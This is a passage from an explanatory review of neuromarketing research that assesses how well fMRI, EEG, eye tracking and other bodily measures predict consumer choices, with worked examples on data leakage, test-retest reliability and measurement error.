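The test is less convincing as evidence that a decision can be predicted before a person makes it. The seven moments included the four seconds in which people gave their answer, so the decoder could use activity from the decision itself. The original three-region model is a weaker decoder, but it is a stricter test of prediction because it used only activity from before that period.

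Of the 40 people in the original experiment, the researchers excluded six for buying fewer than four products in a session and eight for moving their heads too much. In the later sample of 24, they excluded six for buying too little and one for moving too much. The accuracy figures from both tests therefore apply to people who bought enough products and kept still, roughly two-thirds of those scanned.

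### Scans taken when nobody is choosing

People in a shopping task know that they will have to decide within seconds. Several experiments have tested whether brain activity predicts choices when volunteers have no decision to make during the scan.

Lebreton and colleagues' experiment with faces, houses and paintings was an early example, but participants only chose which picture was more pleasant to look at, so their choices had no real consequences.

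Tusche, Bode and Haynes (2010), in *Neural responses to unattended products predict later consumer choices*, showed cars to two groups of volunteers. They told one group to look closely at each car and rate how attractive it was. They distracted the other group while the cars appeared in the background. Afterwards they asked everyone which cars they would be willing to buy. Patterns of activity in the insula and the MPFC predicted the answers equally well in both groups.

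This suggests that the brain responds to something relevant to preference even when a person is busy with another task. That something may not be value, since a decoder could predict the answers of someone who likes sports cars just by recognising a sports car. The answers were also hypothetical, because a study can't easily have participants buy cars.

In *Choice from Non-Choice* (2011), Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues scanned volunteers who were only looking at items, and later had them make choices between those items that had real consequences. They found that activity during viewing predicted the later choices in both the striatum and the MPFC, using exact regions they had fixed beforehand. The study links a region's response to the same person's later choices, which databases of published studies could not do. Predicting better than chance shows that the Bayes factor for a stronger response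 is above 1, but it could still be quite close to 1.

Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, had people choose between two foods based on their packaging, and predicted the choices from fMRI with a modest accuracy of up to 61.2%. The highest accuracy among several brain regions tends to overstate how well that region predicts choices. One of the most predictive regions, the middle occipital gyrus, processes visual information, so a decoder using it may only be detecting how the label looks. The striatum did respond more strongly to preferred packages on average, but a statistically clear average difference can still predict individual choices poorly.

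### A hundred snacks and fifty surprises

The snack experiment by Smith and colleagues is the most careful of these attempts. The 27 volunteers with usable scans learned only after scanning that they would choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, so the model couldn't rely on brain activity from making a decision or preparing to press a button.

Each snack appeared in only one pair, so the training data included no choices involving the snacks in the test pairs. The model therefore could not have succeeded by recognising individual snacks, but it could have done so by detecting a feature that the preferred snacks shared, such as sweetness.

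For just over half of the volunteers, the model predicted choices significantly better than chance, usually with a p-value below 0.01. It was right 68.2% of the time for these people. Its probabilities implied an accuracy of 72.9%, so it was slightly overconfident. Still, when the predicted probability for a snack was 10 percentage points higher, people chose that snack about 8 points more often. This relationship didn't depend on easy pairs in which nearly everyone strongly preferred the same item.

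The model did not reliably beat guessing for the other volunteers. The 68.2% average includes only people whose choices it predicted significantly better than chance, so it was bound to be fairly high. With 50 choices per person, the model must predict at least 32 correctly (64%) to be significantly above chance on a simple one-sided test, and 34 (68%) to reach a p-value below 0.01. If it got half of the remaining volunteers' choices right, its average over everyone was about 60%, close to the figures for shopping and for food packages. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results among 27 people, so it does not explain the successes.

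It isn't clear why the method works for some people and not for others. Some volunteers may have evaluated every snack, while others thought about lunch with friends or tried not to fall asleep. Some may have had weak preferences, which are hard to predict by any method. Grosenick and colleagues also saw signs of two clusters when they plotted their decoders' accuracy for each held-out shopper, so the difference may not be limited to the snack experiment.

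Smith and colleagues intend the method for cases where choice data are missing, but they found out who was predictable by comparing predictions with real choices. For a new person who hasn't made any, a researcher doesn't know whether the scan can predict that person's choices. A partial solution is to collect some choices the person can make, such as between snacks, and check the model on those. The researcher then has to assume that someone whose snack choices are predictable is also predictable for choices that can't be observed.

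Smith and colleagues also predicted the choices of new groups of people, and judged their predictions for new items and new groups accurate enough to show the approach is feasible. But errors about individuals can cancel out in a group forecast, so accurate group forecasts don't show that the method can predict what a particular person wants, and it failed for nearly half of the individuals.

The volunteers also rated how much they liked each snack, but the researchers left testing whether brain data add anything to such ratings for later work. They chose fMRI because it captures almost all of the brain's response to a picture, and hoped that if they found a signal, others could look for a cheaper bodily measure of it, such as pupil size.

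### The figures side by side

Guessing would score 50% in every row of this table. The last column gives other ways of predicting the same choices, where the published data allow a comparison.

| Study | What the model predicted | Accuracy from brain data | Other predictors of the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knutson and colleagues | Purchases, from three regions | 60% | 91% from the person's other choice about the same product; roughly 60% from popularity |
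| Grosenick and colleagues | The same purchases, from the whole brain, in held-out people | 69–75% | As above |
| Grosenick and colleagues | Purchases by new people, of new products | 58–70% | – |
| Van der Laan and colleagues | Choices between packaged foods | Up to 61% | – |
| Smith and colleagues | Surprise choices between snacks, in just over half of the people | 68% | – |

The accuracies in these rows can't be ranked directly. Predicting snack choices (68%) was harder than predicting new shoppers' purchases (70%) because nobody was choosing during the scan, but the 68% leaves out the people for whom the model failed. The first two rows are easier to compare because their data are nearly the same. Using the whole brain seems to raise accuracy by about ten percentage points, although part of that gain may come from brain activity recorded while people were answering.

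Even the best accuracy for new shoppers, 70%, leaves a lot of doubt about any one purchase. At a purchase rate of 30%, if the prediction is that our volunteer will buy the headphones, the chance that she will is only about 50%. If she agreed to buy them earlier in the same session, the chance is 87%.

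## Predicting preference from EEG and cheaper body measures

Few companies can afford to scan their customers with fMRI. Hakim and Levy (2018), in *A gateway to consumers' minds*, estimate that an fMRI scanner costs $1 million to $2 million, plus $500 to $1,000 for each person scanned. The most advanced EEG equipment costs about $50,000, and each extra recording costs very little. Neuromarketing companies therefore use EEG more than any other brain measure, although most academic work on predicting preferences uses fMRI.

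EEG can't isolate activity in the vmPFC or the nucleus accumbens, so researchers look for other signs of preference in scalp voltages. Some use even cheaper measures, such as sweating, pupil size and eye movements.

### Signs of preference at the scalp

Two of the usual measures are parts of the event-related potential, the averaged wave that follows a picture. The N200 is a dip in voltage over the front and centre of the head, roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the picture appears. Researchers associate it with conflict and with events worse than expected, so the dip should be deeper when our volunteer sees a snack she dislikes. The late positive potential (LPP) is a rise further back on the head, from about 400 to 800 milliseconds. It is larger when a picture, especially an emotional one, holds someone's attention. Positive slow waves can follow it for another two seconds.

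Another measure is the strength of the theta rhythm (4 to 7 cycles a second) over the middle of the forehead. Like the N200, midfrontal theta tends to increase when something goes wrong, so it should be weaker for products that people like.

Frontal asymmetry compares the alpha rhythm on the two sides of the forehead:

asymmetry = 100 × (left alpha − right alpha) / (left alpha + right alpha)

Researchers usually take strong alpha as a sign that the cortex underneath is less active. If alpha power is 4 on the left and 6 on the right, the asymmetry is −20, which suggests that the left side is more active. The theory is that activity on the left accompanies an urge to approach something, and activity on the right an urge to avoid it.

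The last common measure is inter-subject correlation. Researchers record several people watching the same advertisement, then compare the rise and fall of one viewer's brain rhythms with the average for everyone else. The idea is that an engaging advertisement makes people's brains respond alike. But a sudden loud noise could also make them respond alike, and someone who loves an advertisement that bores everyone else may respond quite differently from them.

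In *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures*, Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues (2022) looked for consistent findings in 174 papers. They judged frontal asymmetry and the LPP the most reliable signs of preference, though results for both were mixed. Frontal asymmetry was the only measure that could separate positive from negative reactions, and the only one based on brain rhythms that was consistently related to willingness to pay. The LPP seemed to follow the strength of a reaction, whether positive or negative. The evidence linking preference to the N200 and theta was weaker.

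This ranking is only a rough guide, because the review mostly compares how many papers reported a significant effect. It doesn't combine effect sizes or correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Some researchers also rank the measures differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Reference Points Influence the Representation of the N200*, consider the N200 the best indicator of preference, because studies that show people one product at a time have found it consistently.

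The direction of an effect can also depend on what people are watching. Byrne and colleagues report that theta often increases during the memorable parts of advertisements and in response to brands people recognise. A company that sees theta rise could therefore conclude either that its advertisement is memorable or that viewers dislike the product.

### One product at a time

Telpaz, Webb and Levy (2015), in *Using EEG to predict consumers' future choices*, recorded people's brain activity while they looked at single products without choosing between them. The participants then chose between pairs of the same products. At a midfrontal electrode, the N200 was less negative and theta was weaker for preferred products, and these measures predicted the later choices. Predictions were more accurate when the EEG responses to the two products differed more.

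We would expect this if the signals tracked value, since people choose more consistently between products they value very differently. But familiarity could also explain it. Byrne and colleagues associate a larger N200 with unfamiliar brands, and people often prefer brands they know.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the signals still appear when people see two products together. They had 17 students rate 45 kinds of fruit, then recorded EEG responses to each student's five favourites and five least favourites. When the fruits appeared singly, the N200 was more negative and theta was stronger for the disliked ones. They then showed pairs of favourites and pairs of disliked fruits, and neither signal differed reliably between the two kinds of pair. They suggest that people judge a single fruit against what they expected to see, but judge a fruit in a pair partly against the other one. With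 only 17 people, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Still, a researcher who wants to measure a product's value is better off showing it alone, as with fMRI.

A company usually wants to know about one particular product, and averages over several liked or disliked products don't show how well EEG can predict preference for a single one. Goto, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?*, studied individual products using a set of 12, including earphones, chocolates and a shoe rack. They recruited 40 people and analysed data from 36, who saw each product 30 times and then chose between every pair. They ranked the products by how often the group chose them, then compared each product's average wave with those of the six most popular and six least popular products.

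A popular product passed the test if its wave was significantly more positive than the average for the unpopular products and not significantly less positive than the average for the other popular ones. The reverse applied to unpopular products. Across six time windows, products passed 51 of 72 tests (71%). The pass rate was 50% for the N200, 67% for the LPP and 77% for the slow waves.

Both the waves and the ranking were averages over the whole group, so the experiment did not test whether one person's wave showed what that person preferred, and the 71% is not an accuracy rate for predicting people's choices. We also can't compare 71% with the 50% expected from guessing, because a product passed only if it differed significantly from the opposite group, and noise alone would rarely produce such a difference.

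The 72 tests also covered only 12 products. Four of the six popular products passed in every time window, but the second most popular failed in all six windows. In four of them, its wave looked like that of an unpopular product. A company using the EEG to decide what to sell could have rejected this product.

### What EEG adds to a questionnaire

Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Machines learn neuromarketing*, ran one of the few experiments that test whether EEG improves on asking people. Participants wore eight electrodes while they watched commercials for six food products, mixed with comedy sketches. They saw each commercial three times. They then spent 15 minutes on a standard advertising questionnaire about the commercials and the products. Finally, they made 90 choices between pairs of the products and received the product they had picked in one of those choices.

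The researchers had usable data from 31 people. From each viewing they calculated 15 EEG measures: frontal power, asymmetry and inter-subject correlation, each in five frequency bands. They tried to predict whether a commercial was for the product a person chose most often or the one they chose least often, and separately, how the person ranked all six products. They measured error in the rank predictions as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true rank.

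| Prediction | Questionnaire | EEG | Both | Ignoring all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or least preferred product (accuracy) | 64.4% | 66.3% | 68.5% | 50% |
| A person's own ranking (error) | 2.28–2.39 | – | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Ranking from an online survey (error) | 2.15 | – | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| Ranking from YouTube figures (error) | 2.04 | – | 1.78 | 1.71 |

Adding EEG to the questionnaire raised accuracy by about four percentage points. The study had 62 cases to classify (31 people with two products each), so the gain amounts to two or three more correct classifications. The researchers repeated the analysis with 10,000 random divisions of the data, which makes the average more stable but doesn't add people or products. They found the gain statistically significant, but it needs to be replicated in a larger sample.

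Hakim and colleagues report that EEG reduced the error by 20% for people's own rankings and by almost 13% for the other two rankings, but these reductions started from predictions that were worse than an uninformed guess. If we give every product a rank of 3.5, halfway between first and last, the error is 1.71 by our calculation (last column of the table), which is lower than for any of their models. A rank of 3.5 for everything is useless for choosing between products, though, and a model can contain some information and still make large errors.

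Recognising the commercials could also have helped the models. When the researchers held out one person's viewings of a commercial, other people's viewings of it stayed in the training data. Candy was clearly more popular than the other products, so a model that recognised the candy commercial could predict that a new viewer preferred candy. The other five products had similar average ranks, which limits how much recognition would help predict individual preferences. Recognition is a bigger problem for the online and YouTube rankings, because each commercial had the same rank for everyone. The researchers acknowledge that a model could predict these rankings from responses to a commercial's other features, such as brightness.

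EEG alone did about as well as the questionnaire, whereas ratings had done far better than fMRI in the shopping experiment by Knutson and colleagues. This is probably because the questionnaire was a poor guide to choice. It mixed opinions of the commercials with opinions of the products, and its main component correlated with people's rankings at only about 0.3. Hakim and colleagues reply that critics can always ask for a better questionnaire, and that a perfect one is unattainable. That is true, but a company could ask people which of two products they prefer, and the experiment doesn't show that EEG would improve on their answers.

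None of the models could reliably distinguish between the products a person ranked third and fourth. Hakim and colleagues point out that companies usually want to compare similar things, such as two versions of one commercial, and that no neuromarketing study had yet shown that its methods could do this.

### Accuracies close to 100%

Some EEG studies report much higher accuracy. *An intelligent neuromarketing system for predicting consumers' future choice from electroencephalography signals* (Mashrur, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) reports 98.67%, both in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and on people who were not in the training data. *EEG-Based Consumer Behavior Prediction* (Afshar and Azimi, 2025) lists two other studies with about 97%, each with 25 people and 42 product images. *Intelligent analysis of EEG signals to assess consumer decisions* (Phutela and colleagues, 2022), which used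 a cheap single-electrode headset, is at the low end of the range. Byrne and colleagues give its accuracy as 54% to 66%, depending on the method.

There are good reasons to doubt the 98.67% figure. Despite the title of their paper, Mashrur and colleagues predicted whether people had a positive or negative attitude to a product, which is easier than predicting what they will choose. But in the shopping experiment, volunteers who saw the same product twice in one session gave the same answer only about 93% of the time. If attitudes are similarly unstable, even a model that decoded preferences perfectly would struggle to match people's answers 98.67% of the time.

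Byrne and colleagues attribute high accuracies partly to better algorithms. In the studies they reviewed, deep neural networks averaged 89% and regression methods about 59%, but the studies used different people, products and tests. When Hakim and colleagues tried several methods on the same data, the best scored 69% and logistic regression scored 67%. Flaws in a test also tend to inflate the scores of flexible algorithms more, which could explain some of the gap across the reviewed studies.

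The most serious flaw is data leakage, where the training data contain information about the test answers that would not be available in real use. This happens easily in EEG studies because researchers often cut a long recording into many short segments. Suppose our volunteer watches ten 30-second product videos, and likes five of the products but dislikes the rest. A researcher cuts each recording into 30 one-second segments, then randomly assigns a fifth of the 300 segments to the test set and the rest to the training set. Each video then has about 24 segments in the training set and six in the test set.

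Now suppose her EEG contains no information about liking, but segments from the same video resemble each other because of the picture, a loose electrode or how sleepy she was at the time. If the decoder recognises which video a test segment came from 90% of the time, it can give the answer it learned for that video. It guesses the rest and gets half of them right. Its accuracy is then:

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95

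The decoder scores 95% without detecting any preference. If the researcher holds out whole videos, the decoder's expected accuracy falls to 50%. There is also little data, because the 300 segments cover only ten preferences. Random guessing would get eight or more of the ten right about 5% of the time.

Holding out whole videos doesn't help if their order predicts preference. If the volunteer sees the five products she likes first, a decoder only has to distinguish early recordings from late ones, which is often easy because people tire and the electrodes dry out. Researchers can prevent this by showing liked and disliked products in a random order, as Goto and colleagues did with their pictures.

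Testing on new people prevents a decoder from matching segments of one person's recording, so this kind of leakage can't explain the 98.67% that Mashrur and colleagues report for new people. But a decoder can still score well by recognising the products. Suppose 80% of people like each of ten products and 80% dislike each of ten others. A decoder that only recognises products will be right about a new person 80% of the time. If the researcher keeps only products that 95% of people agree about, this rises to 95%. Choosing EEG features from everyone's data before setting aside the test group can also inflate the score, as can choosing fMRI voxels this way.

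Keeping only a person's most extreme reactions also makes the task easier. For example, a decoder might be 90% accurate for the fifth of pairs in which someone strongly prefers one product, and 55% accurate for the rest. Its accuracy on all pairs would be 62%, but a study that tested only the extreme pairs would report 90%. Hakim and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting both their success with the extreme ranks and their failure with the middle ones.

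The right test depends on what the researcher claims the decoder can do:

| Claim | What to hold out | What the decoder should beat |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts one person's choices of new products | All recordings of some products | Her own ratings of those products |
| It predicts new people's choices of the same products | All recordings of some people | The popularity of each product |
| It predicts new people's choices of new products | Some people and some products together | The new people's own ratings |

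The last of these tests needs a lot of data. With 30 people and 40 products, a researcher might hold out six people and eight products. That leaves 24 × 32 = 768 recordings for training and 6 × 8 = 48 for testing. The researcher can't use the other 384, because each involves either a held-out person or a held-out product.

Afshar and Azimi compared algorithms for predicting which products people selected, using recordings of 42 people browsing a supermarket brochure with 144 products. They took the precaution of choosing features using only the training data, which avoids one kind of leakage. But they divided the set of viewings into five parts, apparently without keeping each person's viewings together, so their results don't show how well the models work for new shoppers. This probably didn't distort the results much, because each viewing involved a different product and recognising the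 shopper would not reveal which products she wanted.

Their highest accuracy was 79%, from a model that found only 2% of the purchases. A model that always predicted "no purchase" would have scored about the same. The more useful models found more purchases but had lower overall accuracy. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, identified 51% of purchases and 68% of refusals, an average of about 60%. The best graph neural network, a more complex method that models connections between electrodes, identified 54% and 64%, an average of 59%. These averages are close to the 60% that Knutson and colleagues got from three brain regions with fMRI.

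### Sweat, heartbeat, pupils, faces and gaze

Skin conductance, which increases when a person sweats slightly, is one of the cheapest bodily signals to record. Like changes in heart rate, it mainly follows arousal, or how alert or excited someone is. Our volunteer's hands might sweat because she loves the chocolate on the screen or because the next picture is of a rotting fish. Byrne and colleagues conclude that neither measure can separate positive from negative reactions. They describe a mouthwash study in which heart-rate variability only distinguished strong flavours from weak ones, while frontal asymmetry distinguished between the flavours and predicted which ones people said they preferred.

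An arousal measure can still appear to predict liking if all the products are at least acceptable. Among ordinary snacks, people probably get more excited about the ones they like, so arousal and liking rise together. This could also help explain why the LPP predicted preferences for the household goods that Goto and colleagues used. Including products that people find disgusting would separate arousal from liking, as in the fMRI studies of the vmPFC.

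Pupils also widen with arousal, but they respond to light and mental effort too. A dark wrapper could therefore seem more exciting than a white one, and a complicated label more exciting than a simple one. Researchers can control for light by matching the brightness of the pictures. Good evidence that pupil size alone can predict choices is hard to find. Byrne and colleagues list a study that predicted website clicks with 62% to 71% accuracy, but it combined pupil size with gaze and EEG, so its accuracy doesn't show what pupil size contributed.

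Facial coding detects expressions such as happiness and disgust, using either software or electrodes over the facial muscles. Unlike skin conductance, it can in principle show whether a reaction is positive or negative. But someone may smile at a funny advertisement without wanting the product, and many people show no expression when they look at a product like a bag of pretzels. Byrne and colleagues found only eight papers that combined facial measures with EEG rhythms. They write in their abstract that adding facial expressions greatly improves predictions, yet none of the prediction models in their table included facial measures.

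Eye tracking, which records where people look and for how long, is the most promising of these measures for predicting a choice, because people usually look longer at what they are going to choose. In the data that Afshar and Azimi used, shoppers selected 18 of the 144 products on average, or 12.5%. The analysis included only products viewed for more than half a second, and the published results imply that shoppers selected about 21% of these. Knowing that a shopper viewed a product for that long therefore seems to multiply the odds that she will select it by nearly 2 (the Bayes factor).

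Some of that looking probably happened because the shopper had already decided and was selecting the product. In that case, the eye tracker was recording part of the choice. People also look longer at bright packages and at labels that are hard to read. To test whether gaze reveals a preference before the choice, a researcher would need to record people's gaze while they had no decision to make, as Telpaz and colleagues did with EEG. The researcher would also need to use products that stand out equally.

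Eye tracking may also be useful alongside EEG. Byrne and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which EEG predicted stated preferences better than gaze did, and combining the two worked better than EEG alone. With the combined data, two of the methods reached 70% and 72% accuracy, while a neural network reached 96%. A gap that large is a reason to check for data leakage before concluding that the network decoded preferences.

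## How reliable the measures are and how much data they need

Suppose our volunteer prefers chocolate to pretzels all week, but her measured brain response is stronger for chocolate on Monday and for pretzels on Friday. Even a carefully trained decoder can't make good use of a signal this inconsistent. Test-retest reliability is how consistently a measure ranks the same people or items across two measurements.

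### Ranking people and ranking snacks

Researchers usually report reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC). Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give the formula as:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

The variance between sessions comes from shifts that everyone shares, such as a weaker response the second time because the task is no longer new. The error variance comes from changes that differ from person to person. An ICC of 1 means everyone gets the same score both times, and an ICC near 0 means people's ranking in the first session barely predicts their ranking in the second. By convention, reliability is poor below 0.4, fair from 0.4, good from 0.6 and excellent from 0.75.

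This formula is for ranking people, which matters if a company wants to know which of two shoppers responds more to its advertising. To find out which snack one volunteer prefers, a researcher has to rank the snacks, so the relevant figure is:

reliability = variance between snacks / (variance between snacks + error variance)

Both variances now come from a single person's recordings, and the result can be very different. Suppose that on Monday, Anna's responses to chocolate and pretzels are 5 and 4, and Ben's are 3 and 2. On Friday, Anna's are 3 and 2, and Ben's are 5 and 4. The ranking of the two people has reversed, but both still respond more to chocolate than to pretzels. If Anna's responses had instead gone from 5 and 4 to 4 and 5, her average would have stayed the same, but the order of her snacks would have reversed.

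### How a strong effect can rank people badly

Experimenters often call an effect reliable when it appears in every study. Hedge and colleagues point out that such an effect can be poorly suited to ranking people reliably, because an effect is easiest to replicate when everyone shows it to the same degree. If people hardly differ, even a small measurement error will change their order.

For example, suppose winning money raises accumbens activity by 1 unit on average. People's true responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3. In a sample of 25 people, the average effect would be about 16 times its standard error, so almost any laboratory could replicate it. But the ICC would be only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1.

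Hedge and colleagues found real cases like this when they tested students twice, three weeks apart. In one task, students saw a large letter made up of small ones, such as an H made of S's, and responded faster to the large letter than to the small ones. The effect was highly robust, but its ICC was 0. An impulsiveness questionnaire designed to distinguish between people had ICCs of 0.70 to 0.91.

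Subtracting one condition from another often makes a measure less reliable. In a task where people had to ignore distracting arrows, reaction times with and without the distraction had ICCs of 0.66 and 0.74 in the first group of students, but the difference between them had an ICC of only 0.40. The subtraction removes much of what distinguishes fast people from slow ones and keeps the measurement error from both conditions. Most fMRI measures are differences of this kind, such as the response to winning minus the response to losing.

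### How reliable task fMRI is

*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) pooled results from 56 articles in which people were scanned twice on the same task, with 1,088 participants in total. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.397, just below the range rated as fair reliability. This average excludes studies that reported only their highest ICCs, where the average was 0.705. The paper cites recommended minimums of 0.8 for clinical use and 0.9 for interpreting one person's score.

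Old scanners and inconsistent methods could have lowered the average, so the researchers also analysed two newer data sets. The Human Connectome Project had scanned 45 people twice, about 140 days apart, on seven tasks. The Dunedin Study, which has followed people born in one New Zealand city in 1972–73, had scanned 20 people twice on four tasks. The average ICC in the regions that the tasks were meant to activate was 0.25 in the first data set and 0.31 in the second. Measures of brain anatomy from the same people were far more reliable, with ICCs above 0.9 for average cortical thickness, so the scanners were capable of precise measurement.

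People's behaviour can also be much steadier than their brain activity. In *The YOUth cohort study*, the behavioural measures from an inhibition task had an average ICC of 0.85, while the two brain measures from the same task averaged 0.44 and 0.52.

These results describe how consistently scans rank people relative to one another. Elliott and colleagues excluded studies of whether activity patterns were stable within individuals, so an average of 0.397 doesn't mean that a scan would be equally unreliable at ranking one volunteer's snack preferences. They also warn against firm conclusions about any particular task, because most retest samples are small. With 20 people, an estimated ICC of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from zero to about 0.65.

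### Reward tasks

Both newer data sets included a reward task aimed at the ventral striatum. In the Connectome Project this was the gambling task, and its reliability in that region was poor, with an ICC below 0.4. Speer and colleagues' reward signature nevertheless distinguished wins from losses on the same task in 73% of people. The two findings are compatible because the 73% figure comes from comparing two conditions within each person.

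The pooled studies also give a reason to prefer the vmPFC to the accumbens: ICCs were higher on average in the cortex than in subcortical structures, which include the accumbens. But accumbens measures aren't always poor. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* cites ICCs above 0.5 for accumbens responses to large gains, measured two and a half years apart. The study's own task, which tests how cues linked to reward affect an unrelated action, showed good reliability between two halves of the data but poor reliability between sessions.

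Checking a measure within one session is therefore not enough if a company wants to use it next month. *Test-Retest Reliability of Neural Correlates of Response Inhibition and Error Monitoring* reached a similar conclusion with a different task. Reliability was generally higher within a session than between sessions, and the first predicted the second poorly. Some regions with strong activity had low reliability, so a researcher can't identify a reliable region by the strength of its activity alone.

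Researchers need a lot of people to estimate reliability precisely. *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates* examines how analysis choices affect the reliability of a task in which people try to win money. It uses data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has released scans of about 11,000 American children aged 9–10 and about 7,000 from a second round at ages 11–13. The researchers planned to find out how many children they needed for a stable average intraclass correlation (ICC) by starting with 525 and adding more, up to 2,000, if the estimate was still changing by more than 0.15. Even an ICC from thousands of children would need careful interpretation, because their responses to reward may change as they grow up, which would lower the ICC even without measurement error.

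### What unreliability does to a correlation

Measurement error makes two things look less closely related than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose people's brain responses to products are perfectly correlated with how much they like shopping. A researcher measures the brain responses with a reliability of 0.4, about the average for task fMRI, and liking for shopping with a questionnaire that has a reliability of 0.83. The observed correlation would be √(0.4 × 0.83), or about 0.58, so the brain responses would appear to explain only a third of the variation between people in how much they like shopping. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.29.

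Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates the true correlation. When Hedge and colleagues did this for two tests of self-control, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90, though they caution that the result is only an estimate. The correction doesn't help predict what a particular person will do, because it doesn't remove the error from that person's score.

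Unreliable measures require larger samples. If two perfectly reliable measures have a correlation of 0.3, a study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Elliott and colleagues calculate that this rises to more than 214 if the brain measure has an ICC of 0.397, even if the other measure is perfect. At that reliability, detecting a correlation of 0.1 requires about 2,000 people. The median fMRI study they cite had fewer than 30 participants.

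Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) argued in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* that studies relating differences between people's brains to differences in their cognition or mental health need very large samples. A company's claim that "people with a strong accumbens response spend more" is of a similar kind, so a study of thirty shoppers would be weak support for it.

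Researchers dispute exactly how many people a study needs. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied that models combining signals from many regions can replicate with fewer people than tests of one voxel at a time. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue that better study design also improves replicability. In *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) question a way of estimating replicability from the data themselves, so estimates of the number of people needed may also be wrong.

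A decoder trained on one volunteer's choices compares her responses with each other, so it needs more snacks and more recordings of her response to each one, rather than thousands of volunteers. A researcher would still need many volunteers to find out how often the method works.

### Better tasks and longer recordings

Designing tasks to measure differences between people can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports versions of standard attention tasks that distinguish reliably between people in fewer than 100 trials each. Those results are for behaviour, so the reliability of fMRI tasks would need to be tested separately.

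In a preference experiment, using snacks that the volunteer values very differently increases the variance between snacks, which raises both reliability and a decoder's accuracy. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the items tested.

Elliott and colleagues also recommend combining information across voxels and collecting more data from each person. Long scans reliably measure how activity in different regions rises and falls together, and the team thinks longer recordings may make task measures more reliable too. Task length made no clear difference to reliability across the studies they pooled, but those studies also differed in many other ways.

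The benefit of repetition is easy to calculate if the errors in different showings are independent:

reliability of the average = variance between snacks / (variance between snacks + error variance / number of showings)

Suppose the error variance for one showing is nine times the variance between snacks, which gives a reliability of 0.1. The table shows how reliability changes as the number of showings increases, assuming the eleven seconds per showing that Smith and colleagues used. The third column gives the highest correlation the measure could have with a perfect measure of value.

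| Showings of each snack | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Scanner time, 20 snacks | Scanner time, 100 snacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 4 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 11 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 40 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 hours | 25 hours |

The early repetitions help most. Going from one showing to eleven raises reliability by 0.45, while going from 36 to 81 raises it by only 0.10 and more than doubles the scanning time. These figures are also optimistic, because a volunteer who has seen the same pretzels 80 times is probably no longer thinking about how they taste. If the researcher spreads the scans over several weeks, the volunteer's preferences may change.

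Repeating a measurement also can't remove an error that is the same every time. If a measure responds to the brightness of a product's wrapper, averaging will make it a very reliable measure of brightness. High reliability is necessary for reading someone's preferences accurately, but it doesn't show that the researcher is measuring preference.

### A signal that drives choice but predicts it badly

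In *Neural Random Utility*, Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) show how a brain region could drive choices and still predict them poorly. They reanalysed data from 12 people in the experiment by Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues. Participants saw each of 20 items 11 times over about an hour in the scanner, then chose between every pair twice. They chose differently the second time on 9.3% of the pairs.

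Economists often explain such changes with a random utility model, in which a person chooses whichever option has the higher value at that moment, and the values vary from one moment to the next. Webb and colleagues connect this model to brain activity. Each item i produces a value signal vᵢ, which fluctuates, and the process of comparing items adds some noise ηᵢ:

uᵢ = vᵢ + ηᵢ

The person takes the item with the higher u. If V is an item's average value signal, the probability of choosing chocolate is:

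P(chocolate over pretzels) = Φ((V for chocolate − V for pretzels) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic curve, and σ is the standard deviation of the combined noise. This experiment couldn't separate noise in the volunteer's values from noise in the comparison. If her values fluctuate, she may get what she wants most on both occasions even though she switches, but if the comparison is noisy, at least one of her choices may be a mistake.

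The scanner adds a further error:

measured signal = a + b × v + measurement error

This last error does not affect what the person chooses, but it hides the signal from the researcher. It also makes the relationship between brain activity and choice appear weaker than it really is, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that a region is irrelevant.

Webb and colleagues could estimate the size of the measurement error because people faced every pair twice. The measured difference between two items, and so its error, is the same for both choices, while the choice noise is new each time. They found that the standard deviation of the measurement error was about 4.7 times σ, so over 95% of the variance in their model was measurement error. They regard this as an upper bound because their method tends to overestimate the error.

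Suppose the average value signal for chocolate exceeds the one for pretzels by σ. The volunteer will choose chocolate 84% of the time, and a researcher who measured those averages perfectly would predict her choices correctly 84% of the time. With a measurement error of 4.7σ, chocolate's measured signal is higher only 58% of the time, and the researcher's accuracy falls to about 56%. If all the error were independent between showings, four times as much scanning would halve it and raise accuracy to 61%, and a hundred times as much, or about 100 hours, would raise accuracy to 83%.

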